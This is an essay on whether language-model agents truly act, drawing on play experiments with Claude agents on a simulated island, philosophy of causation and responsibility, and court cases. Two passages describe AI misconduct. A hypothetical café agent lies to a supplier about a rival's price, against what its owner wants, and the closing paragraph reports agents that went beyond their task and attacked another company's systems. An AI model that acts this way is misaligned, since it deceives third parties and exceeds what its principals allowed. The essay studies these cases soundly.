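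All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, which Szeider takes as a sign of a stable tendency in each model. But three runs are few, and he set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable word, between 0 and 0.2. In that range the model nearly always picks the most probable word, so runs with the same model and prompt would be likely to resemble one another. However, xAI's Grok 4 also ran at zero and showed a different pattern each time.

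Szeider does not claim that the agents were conscious, and thinks that training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of what they wrote. In one of his tests, each of the six models rated all 18 histories on a ten-point scale from no experience to full human consciousness. GPT-5 gave its own histories an average of 1.0 and Sonnet 4 gave its own 8.3, while a single history could receive anything from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it. A model's statements about its inner life are therefore poor evidence of whether it has one, and no evidence of what started the model.

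### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed each of thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, alone on a simulated island for thirty hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received a text description of the scene and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw an object. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the conversation but kept the agent's files, including one for what had happened and one for what it had learned.

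No message mentioned an activity. Each hour started with the word "Begin", and whenever the model ended its turn, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A file called SOUL.md described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.

The agents started from identical conditions but soon did different things. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, set up ten cubes as pins and bowled the rock at them, and spent its later hours laying out constellations. When it threw the ring too hard and lost it in the sea, it built a heart out of cubes and called it a memorial to the ring. Agent 12 laid out a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. The figures included an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat.

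Agent 12 was also the only one that never climbed on to a raised platform. Early on, it had tested jumping and written a note that jumping was useless for climbing. This was wrong, but the agent marked it as verified and added a warning not to waste time on it. It read that warning at the start of every later hour. In Dretske's terms, "Begin" was the triggering cause each time, and the note was part of the structuring cause. The agent had written the note itself, although people had built the island and trained the model.

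Agent 10 once reported fifty cycles of juggling two cubes. It then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down, so its program must have been catching the cubes before they had really left. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, though nobody else had set a standard for juggling or checked the result. Cancelling the record comes closer to rejecting an aim or a result for a reason than anything in Szeider's transcripts. The agent may have been applying a habit to a new object, since coding assistants have had a lot of training in spotting suspicious test results. But people's scruples often come from practice too, so the agent could still have had a reason.

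Cloos and colleagues call this behaviour play because it has four outward marks: rules the agent made up, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that it pursued for their own sake and easily changed. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed it. Bowling is a human game, but one agent put eight cubes in a circle and tried to hop round it without touching the ground. This modest invention counts against Noë's claim that computers only make moves in games that people have set up.

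The same experiment, however, suggests that the model does not reliably start acting on its own. It often ended its turn and waited, and the run would have ended there without the automatic reply. The flies, by contrast, kept going for half an hour without prompting. Even with the automatic reply, Cloos and colleagues found that an agent left in one long conversation became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, which is partly why they cleared the conversation every hour. After building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then answered each request to continue with a single full stop.

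### The same island without the description

An agent that reads in SOUL.md that it is curious and easily bored may behave that way only because of the file, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude Opus 4.7 agents without it. They also cut their own addition to the system prompt down to the location of the agent's files, the fact that the files would last, and how to reach the island. After thirty hours, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

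This result makes it unlikely that the description of a curious character produced the building, climbing and drawing, but three other things may still have suggested what to do. The island had loose cubes and a hill too high to reach by jumping, which made building and climbing obvious things to try. The automatic reply still told the agents to do whatever they wanted, which implied that they wanted something. The memory files also kept their original instructions. Those in the knowledge file advised the agent to mark unverified beliefs as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which is a strong hint to do experiments.

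The comparison is also coarse. It involves five agents against thirteen, and a language model listed their activities from what they had written in their files, using a fixed set of labels. An agent that built one tower in thirty hours would look the same on this list as one that built fifty, so the shorter prompt could have made the agents less active or less inventive without changing the range of labels.

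In the table of experiments, these five agents had no task and only faint suggestions, but they still received more than a bare signal. Of the language model experiments, only Xu and colleagues' used a bare signal. They sent a chat model an opening marker, and it produced the kind of question users ask. A cleaner version of the island experiment would use a meaningless reply and blank memory files. If the agents still built and explored, the cause would have to be the island, the model and whatever general instructions came with the coding assistant.

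### Why some models explore and others stop

The choice of model mattered more than the description of a curious agent. Cloos and colleagues gave the full prompt, including SOUL.md, to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents did. Each model ran in its own company's coding software, which may account for part of the difference.

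So an agent told in its prompt that it was curious often did very little, while an agent told nothing of the kind did a great deal. The prompt didn't cause this difference, which most likely came from training. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of this in *Look Before You Leap*. They put agents into simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games for up to 100 steps, with no goal except to explore freely and gather useful information. They scored each agent by the share of places, objects and possible actions it discovered.

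Agents trained with rewards for completing tasks explored poorly, often stopping early or returning to the same few things. Ye and colleagues then alternated ordinary training with rounds in which the reward was the exploration score, and the agents explored much more widely. Engineers can thus choose whether to train an agent to explore.

A model whose tendency to explore comes from training is still the one exploring, just as children are the ones playing even though natural selection and experience gave them their tendency to explore. But the training result does show that removing a task doesn't reveal what a model is like apart from its training. When the prompt gives less instruction, training determines more of what the model does.

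### Whether the agents stay tied to their inputs

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* argues that no amount of freedom would make such agents resemble people. Its argument about language models starts from the fact that a model always produces an output when it receives an input, and never otherwise. Chomsky objected to Skinner's account because nobody could name the stimulus until the person had spoken. That objection does not apply to language models, because anyone can identify the input before the model responds.

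The manuscript accepts that models' outputs suit the situation more and more often, but calls this "functional appropriateness". People trained successive models until their outputs met human needs, so a model either functions or malfunctions by a human standard. Even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though new and correct, was a product of what the model had received. Agents' actions also serve goals that people gave them, even if time passes between the goal and the action.

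One possible objection is that an agent might behave more freely in an open environment. The manuscript's test case is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents posted more than 120,000 times within days and discussed forming unions and a religion called Crustafarianism, which startled many people. But according to the manuscript, people had to register their agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and a recurring signal called a heartbeat then brought the agents back.

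This is a good reason to set Moltbook aside. If an owner named the subject, the post is no evidence that the agent chose it, and a reader cannot tell which posts had their subjects chosen by owners. The site is therefore weak evidence for both sides. The island is a better test because no person intervened during a run and the researchers kept a complete record. It is also a problem for the manuscript's claim that agents always serve identifiable human goals, since it is hard to name the person whose goal was a sailboat made of cubes. The researchers wanted to see what the agents would do, but any behaviour, including sitting still, would have served that purpose.

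The manuscript's main argument depends on two senses in which a model can be tied to its input. A model is tied to its input in one sense because it can't run without one. The comparison with human speech requires a stronger sense, in which the input determines what the model produces. Someone who knew only that the software was about to send "Please don't stop" could predict that the model would write something, but not that it would go bowling. Calling that message the stimulus for bowling would repeat Skinner's mistake.

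A defender could answer that the real input is the whole context, including the agent's notes, the state of the island and everything the agent has written that hour. That context does fix the probabilities of the next word, and researchers could check this by running the model on it a thousand times. They can't do the same with a dinner guest, whom nobody can return to the same moment even twice. But most of the context is the agent's own earlier output, so it is more like the guest's memories and state of mind than a stimulus in the surroundings. If anyone could repeat the evening, the guest might also say the same few things with the same probabilities. Researchers can't check this for the guest as they can for the model, which leaves open whether the guest's remarks are any freer.

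### Whether choosing without a task is curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues accept that language model agents explore, but not that they do so out of curiosity. Raising the temperature, trying several answers or looking things up changes what goes into the model or how the software picks from the results, but it doesn't change the model's weights. In their view, the agent therefore varies its behaviour without improving its picture of the world.

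They take their idea of curiosity from several decades of work on machines that reward themselves for learning. Early versions rewarded surprise, but a machine of that kind can get stuck in front of a television that shows random static, because static never stops being surprising. Later versions rewarded progress in prediction, which static cannot provide. From this tradition, Amayuelas and colleagues derive four conditions for a curious agent:

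1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the current episode.
3. It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context.

Agents with no set problem must meet a fifth condition, which is to decide for themselves what is worth finding out. In one example, an agent studies a new material. It is curious if it holds competing hypotheses, works out which experiment would best distinguish between them, and runs that one next. Trying varied ideas in any order and keeping a list of the failures is only sampling.

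The island agents met more of these conditions than the title *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* suggests. Agent 9 noticed that cubes it threw while jumping went much higher, and guessed that a cube took on the agent's own speed. If so, a throw on the way down from a jump should peak lower than a throw from the ground. It tested this, and the cube peaked at 8.07 units, compared with 8.77 from the ground. The island's designers had not known about this rule, which another language model had added when it wrote the island's program.

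Cloos and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything lasting. They gave the thirteen experienced agents and thirteen new ones an hour to work on each of four set goals. The two groups used the same model and differed only in their files.

| Goal | After thirty hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
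| Put objects on the highest hill | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block on to that hill from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

Experience sometimes hurt performance. Two of the experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any the new agents built. One of the weakest builders had a note saying that placing blocks was unreliable and throwing them was better. When the researchers deleted that false belief from its files, its towers got taller. Deleting true beliefs made agents perform worse. There were only enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more. One agent built only two towers after losing its notes about this, down from about six. Another took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the hill after losing its notes on throwing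 while jumping.

These results fit the fourth condition well, because the knowledge survived the hourly clearing of the conversation and disappeared with the notes. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a very similar test, in which the accuracy of an agent's predictions should survive a reset that keeps its stored files but not one that wipes them. The island tests measured towers and throws instead, and an agent could follow a written recipe for making more cubes without predicting anything.

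The third condition separates curiosity from sampling, and the island study does not show whether it was met. Agent 9's throw on the way down looks like an action chosen for what it would reveal, but it might also be a pattern the model learned from written accounts of experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of several actions that are about equally useful for its task, and whether that preference disappears when researchers remove the signal that rewards learning. This test would be hard to run on a language model because nobody knows whether such a signal exists or where it would be. Their own rule for such systems is that curiosity has not been demonstrated, a weaker claim than their general statement that present agents do not explore curiously.

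Even if the agents were not curious, they may still have chosen what to do. Someone who whittles a stick on a long afternoon may not want to learn anything, but has still decided to whittle it.

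## Whether the person who starts a process is the one who acts

The island agent bowled a rock at ten cubes in a session that began when its software sent the word "Begin". Nobody would say that the researchers who wrote that word were bowling. Yet the relay premise roughly implies this, since it treats the agent as only passing on their act. The premise seems much more plausible for a thrown stone, which breaks a window only because somebody threw it. Testing the premise requires some account of how far a person's act extends through the things and people it affects.

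### How far an act extends

Suppose Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that we can say Peter's opening the door caused Paul's death, Peter's startling him caused it, or Peter killed him. This became known as the accordion effect, because a description of what someone did can stretch to include the results or shrink to leave them out. According to Fockner's *What is the accordion effect?* (2013), Feinberg wanted to uncover the causal claim implicit in verbs such as "kill", so he applied the effect only where such a verb exists. English has no such verb for causing an accident, so his version does not cover a driver who runs a red light and causes one. Donald Davidson dropped the requirement and held that an agent causes whatever the agent's actions cause.

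Davidson thought that a longer description still describes the same action. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. He performs one action with four descriptions, and it counts as his action because he meant to do at least one of the things described. Davidson concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, objects that the body is part of nature too. A patient with a paralysed arm may try to raise it and fail, so by the same reasoning people never do more than try. On either view, the person's own part ends very early, although people still credit them with what follows.

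Davidson also noticed that if Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, people say that Jones broke the window and that the ball broke it, but not that the bat did. The ball only passed on a movement, so the relay premise cannot be a rule about the word "break". Defenders of the premise could reply that the ball broke the window only in the sense in which the sun melts chocolate, and that Jones alone did it for a purpose.

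H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that responsibility for the results of an act normally stops at someone else's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with a forest fire that somebody started. If a breeze spreads it, the breeze is a mere circumstance and people still trace the damage to whoever started the fire, but if a second person pours petrol on the flames, they trace it to that person. Honoré argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the law* that without such a limit, a student's success in an examination would belong equally to the parents, teachers and friends who made it possible.

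*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, traces the limit to the assumption that if one person's will controls an act, the act cannot also be somebody else's doing. Feinberg rejected this. He thought that people often trigger one another's voluntary acts, and that an act can belong more or less to the person who performs it. Most of the explanation lies in that person's "own complicated self" if a slight and ordinary stimulus is enough, but if it took an overwhelming one, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it.

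In the English case *R v Wallace*, a woman threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, Mr van Dongen, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. At his request, doctors in Belgium gave him a lethal injection in January 2017. The National Archives' *Wallace, R v* records that the trial judge held his request and the doctors' injection to be free and voluntary acts that broke the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the murder charge to a jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that, by Feinberg's standard, she did cause the death, because he had clung to life until doctors ruled out any improvement.

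If that is right, the request was van Dongen's own act and his death was still partly her doing. The relay premise rules this out because it attributes the whole act to whoever started the process. Blomberg goes further than Feinberg and argues that someone can be fully to blame for another person's free act merely by intentionally creating the conditions that cause it. Someone can be fully to blame without being the only one to blame, so the fact that a person started a chain does not show that nobody later in it acted.

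### A gun, a letter and an errand

In 1967 an Iowa couple named Briney tied a shotgun to a bed in an empty farmhouse they owned and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. They first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to hit an intruder's legs. About five weeks later, Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and was shot in the leg when he opened the door. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

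The Brineys set the gun up, but Katko set it off. If the relay premise refers to the triggering cause, it implies that Katko shot himself and the gun merely helped. To give the right answer, the premise has to refer to the structuring cause, which was the couple's wiring. That version works well because the Brineys had decided in advance what would make the gun fire and roughly where it would hit, and the gun added nothing to their plan. Katko did not make an informed intervention by opening the door, because he did not know about the gun. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) discusses the view that one person's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it. On that view, the Brineys would still have been causally responsible if a neighbour had noticed the trap and left it there.

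A person can tell someone something by letter even if she dies before it is read. Suppose a woman posts a letter on Monday to tell her brother that she forgives him. She dies on Tuesday, and he reads the letter on Thursday. She has told him, and the postal workers have not, since they didn't know what the letter said. But it is odd to say that she told him on Thursday, when she was dead, or on Monday, when he had heard nothing. On Davidson's approach, her action was over when she posted the letter, but it could truly be described as telling him only once he had read it, just as a meal can truly be described as a man's last only once he has died.

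The letter fits the relay premise even better than the gun does, because every word in it is hers. But if the brother then gives his savings to charity, he is the one who gives the money away, though the letter may have prompted him.

Suppose the owner of a café tells an agent loop to keep looking for cheaper coffee beans. Three weeks later, after several suppliers have refused a discount, the agent falsely tells one of them that a rival has offered a lower price. The owner never thought of this tactic and would have forbidden it.

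Her instruction is one of the causes of the false message, so by Davidson's principle she is a cause of whatever the supplier loses by it. But she did not lie, since she did not know the supplier had received a message. The people who trained the model had never heard of the café, so they did not lie to the supplier either. The Brineys had planned the shooting that their gun carried out, but nobody had planned a lie for the agent to tell. Either the agent did something that no person did, or the supplier came to believe a falsehood without anyone having lied. The relay premise cannot settle which, because it attributes the act to a person who did not perform it.

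Hart and Honoré's limit does not decide the case either. If the message were a free, deliberate and informed act, it would normally relieve the owner of responsibility, but if the agent is like a breeze, the damage traces back to her. Feinberg's standard allows something in between. An order to find cheaper beans is a slight stimulus, and the agent's training and the refusals it had met explain much more of why it bluffed instead of asking again. But a shout can also set off an avalanche whose size is explained by the snow, so a weak trigger shows how little of the result came from the person who supplied it, not that what followed was an action.

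The agent's bluff served the owner's purpose, but the same bluff from an employee would have served it too, and nobody would say that the employee had done nothing. This is a problem for any defender of the premise who claims instead that artefacts pass on people's purposes rather than their particular acts.

### People whom someone else designed

Unlike the agent, the employee was not made for a purpose. Two philosophers have imagined people who were. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes a man called Plum who kills White for personal gain. In each of four versions, Plum weighs his reasons, acts on a desire he endorses in Frankfurt's sense, and would have acted differently if his reasons had been different enough. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes. The table follows Pereboom's revised version of 2014.

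| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly when he decides to kill |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists strengthen his selfish reasoning by remote control just before he decides |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | His community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything |

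Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in case 4 either. If Pereboom is right, nobody is responsible in a world where the past determines everything. Critics suspected that readers were only reacting to the sinister neuroscientists. Pereboom replied that readers would reach the same verdict if the machine controlling Plum had formed by chance.

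In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele tells a story in which a goddess called Diana intervenes only once. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time, so she assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. The universe is deterministic, and Diana has worked out from its laws that the zygote will grow into a man called Ernie, who will think carefully and then do what brings the event about. Ernie has as much self-control as anyone could have. If Diana's plan means that he does not act freely, it is hard to see why a person from an ordinary zygote in the same universe would be any freer. Mele presents this argument without committing himself to its conclusion.

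Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if past events determine what they do. Some answer Pereboom by looking for a relevant difference between his cases. Michael McKenna (2008) instead accepts that there is none and works through the cases in reverse. An ordinary man in a deterministic world is not obviously blameless, so neither is Plum in case 1. John Martin Fischer (2011) makes a similar point about Ernie. An ordinary couple could have conceived the same zygote, and what somebody was thinking thirty years ago does not change what Ernie can now do or understand.

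Fischer's reply seems right, because Diana never intervenes again. McKenna's reply is harder to accept for case 1, because the neuroscientists could watch Plum and adjust him again. By Dennett's definition, this gives them some control over Plum, which the past events in case 4 don't have.

Like Strawson's regress, though, these arguments are about freedom and responsibility. Pereboom and Mele assume that Plum kills White and that Ernie does what he has decided to do. Pereboom revised his first case after critics objected that Plum would not be an agent at all if neuroscientists produced his every state from moment to moment. Someone can therefore act even if another person designed them to perform that very act. This removes one argument that machines cannot act, but it doesn't support the claim that they do, because Pereboom's and Mele's cases are about human beings who can already weigh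 reasons.

### Whose act it is when a machine does the work

The philosopher Deborah Johnson gives perhaps the most careful defence of something like the relay premise in "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006). She uses the standard account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause a bodily movement, which affects others. She grants that a computer's internal states can cause outward behaviour that affects people, but argues that the computer is not a moral agent because it has no intentions to act. She also denies that computers are neutral objects like stones. Their designers build purposes into them and users add their own, so a person who acts with a computer acts with the designer's intentions as well.

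Johnson's account fits the spring gun very well, and it improves on the simple relay premise because Johnson identifies more than one person behind the machine. It fits the café less well, because the designers intended to make a helpful program and the owner intended to save money, but neither intended to deceive the supplier. Johnson could answer that the deception was a design failure and nobody's act.

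Andreas Matthias had already argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that such cases would become common. He thought people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A manufacturer who writes every rule meets this condition, and so does an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict, and then neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control. The machine is hardly a better candidate for responsibility. *Beyond Personhood* (2024), which discusses whether an AI system could be morally responsible, lists "the control required for choosing between the options" among the conditions.

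Matthias's gap is real for particular outcomes, but narrower than it sounds. A company that sells a machine whose behaviour it knows it cannot predict has decided to take that risk, and people can blame it for that decision. The gap also doesn't settle who acts. A three-year-old boy who turns on the tap and lets the bath overflow has still acted, even if his parents were reasonably busy elsewhere and perhaps nobody is to blame.

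The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected the search for a single actor and counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer or a door closer. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he considered the dispute over whether guns or people kill people, and answered that a person holding a gun is a new actor with possibilities that neither had alone. This explains why giving someone a tool can change what they set out to do. But his definition is about as broad as the one Floridi and Sanders began with, which included earthquakes. It would not help the supplier much, since the owner, the agent and the email server all made a difference to the false message.

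In *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) asks who flies an Airbus that takes 240 tourists to Tenerife, and answers that the flight consists of many actions distributed among people, machines and programs. He ranks technical objects in five levels, from passive ones such as hammers to systems whose parts coordinate themselves. A train's brake moves up these levels as engineers add a motor, then a sensor that provides feedback, then a program that starts braking on its own, and finally communication between the brakes on different wheels. Rammert thinks that ordinary mechanical language is enough for the lower levels, and that talk of agency becomes useful only when the parts of a system select their own behaviour and can change the framework that someone gave them.

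He compares software agents to business agents, who must serve a principal's general aims but can choose how. That describes the café's agent accurately. But the scale is designed to measure only how a system performs, not what kind of thing it is. A system could reach the top level even if all its purposes came from people, so Johnson would not see reaching it as a reason to change her mind.

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that scales of this sort are a mistake, because agency is a status that people give one another, not a property that a thing has more or less of. The status comes with accountability. Others can praise or blame an agent, and an agent can have rights and duties and owe people reasons. They examined six definitions of software and robotic agents from the 1990s, including those of Wooldridge and Jennings and of Franklin and Graesser. All six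 covered an agent's control over its behaviour, but only one involved any kind of accountability. They ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They also warn against "agency washing", in which a company calls its product an agent to avoid liability.

The warning is sensible, but it creates a problem for their theory. If agency is only what people ascribe, a company that persuades everybody that its product is an agent has made it one. To call this washing, Timaite and Castelle need some way for an ascription to be wrong. They could call the mistake political, because it lets powerful people escape blame. But a castaway catches her own fish even with nobody to hold her to account, so their theory explains who has to answer for an act much better than who performs it.

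In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to take its actions as its own. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that they have broken it, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

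The sampling in Keshet's title is the random choice of each word, which lets a model give different answers to the same question and so seem to choose. Keshet replies that randomness makes an outcome less predictable but doesn't make anyone its author. He is surely right, since a computer would not become an agent if electrical noise determined when it ran a backup. But this shows only that sampling is not enough for choosing. A process with some randomness might still include a choice, as human decisions presumably do if nerve cells are noisy.

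Keshet's argument therefore depends on his claim that language models cannot respond to reasons. As support, he cites their training on human texts, in which he says sampling plays no part. That is not true of later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from outputs it has sampled itself. Keshet also points out that a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep promises and elsewhere a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves as well, and a model that receives both statements together can often revise one of them. Keshet would call the revision statistical selection, and it may be. But a description of a juror's nerve cells would not include reasons either, so describing the mechanism does not show that reasons are absent.

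Keshet accepts that an action can be free even if earlier causes determine it. His objection to language models would therefore apply equally to a model that had started by itself, without anyone else training or prompting it. Someone who agrees with everything he says can still reject the relay premise. His conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which dogs and small children lack even though they plainly do things.

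### Who answers in law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no one knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The official comments treat the machine as a tool and attribute the necessary intention to its programming and use. This makes the relay premise a legal rule, and it lets a shop sell goods overnight without anyone having to settle whether its computer can agree to anything.

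Singapore's Court of Appeal had to look for that intention in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a currency exchange, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake the other side had known about. No person had known anything at the time of the trades, so the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed from the writing of the program up to the trades. In Dretske's terms, the court looked for knowledge in the structuring cause. That was fairly straightforward because the programs always gave the same output for the same input. It would be much harder with the café's agent, because nobody wrote its bluff.

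In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion a remarkable submission, held that the chatbot was part of the website, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

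The ruling is a good answer to agency washing, but it is not evidence that the chatbot did nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can be legally responsible for harm they did not cause, because the law makes them bear the risk of it. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs and owners for their dogs' bites, but nobody concludes that the employee or the dog did nothing. In modern law, only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible, so a court has to find one of these to hold responsible, whatever it thinks about machines.

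A later US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, applied the word "agent" to a company that made software. Derek Mobley claimed that Workday's software for screening job applicants had discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal court in California let part of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used the software. The court relied on the allegation that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and did not simply apply the employers' own criteria. It did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred. The software's alleged role in the decisions strengthened the case against the company that made it, which is the reverse of what Air Canada had hoped.

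In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described how its agents had gone beyond their assigned task during a test that July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself had to answer for this: it contained the agents and published the report, and a US senator then opened an inquiry into the company.
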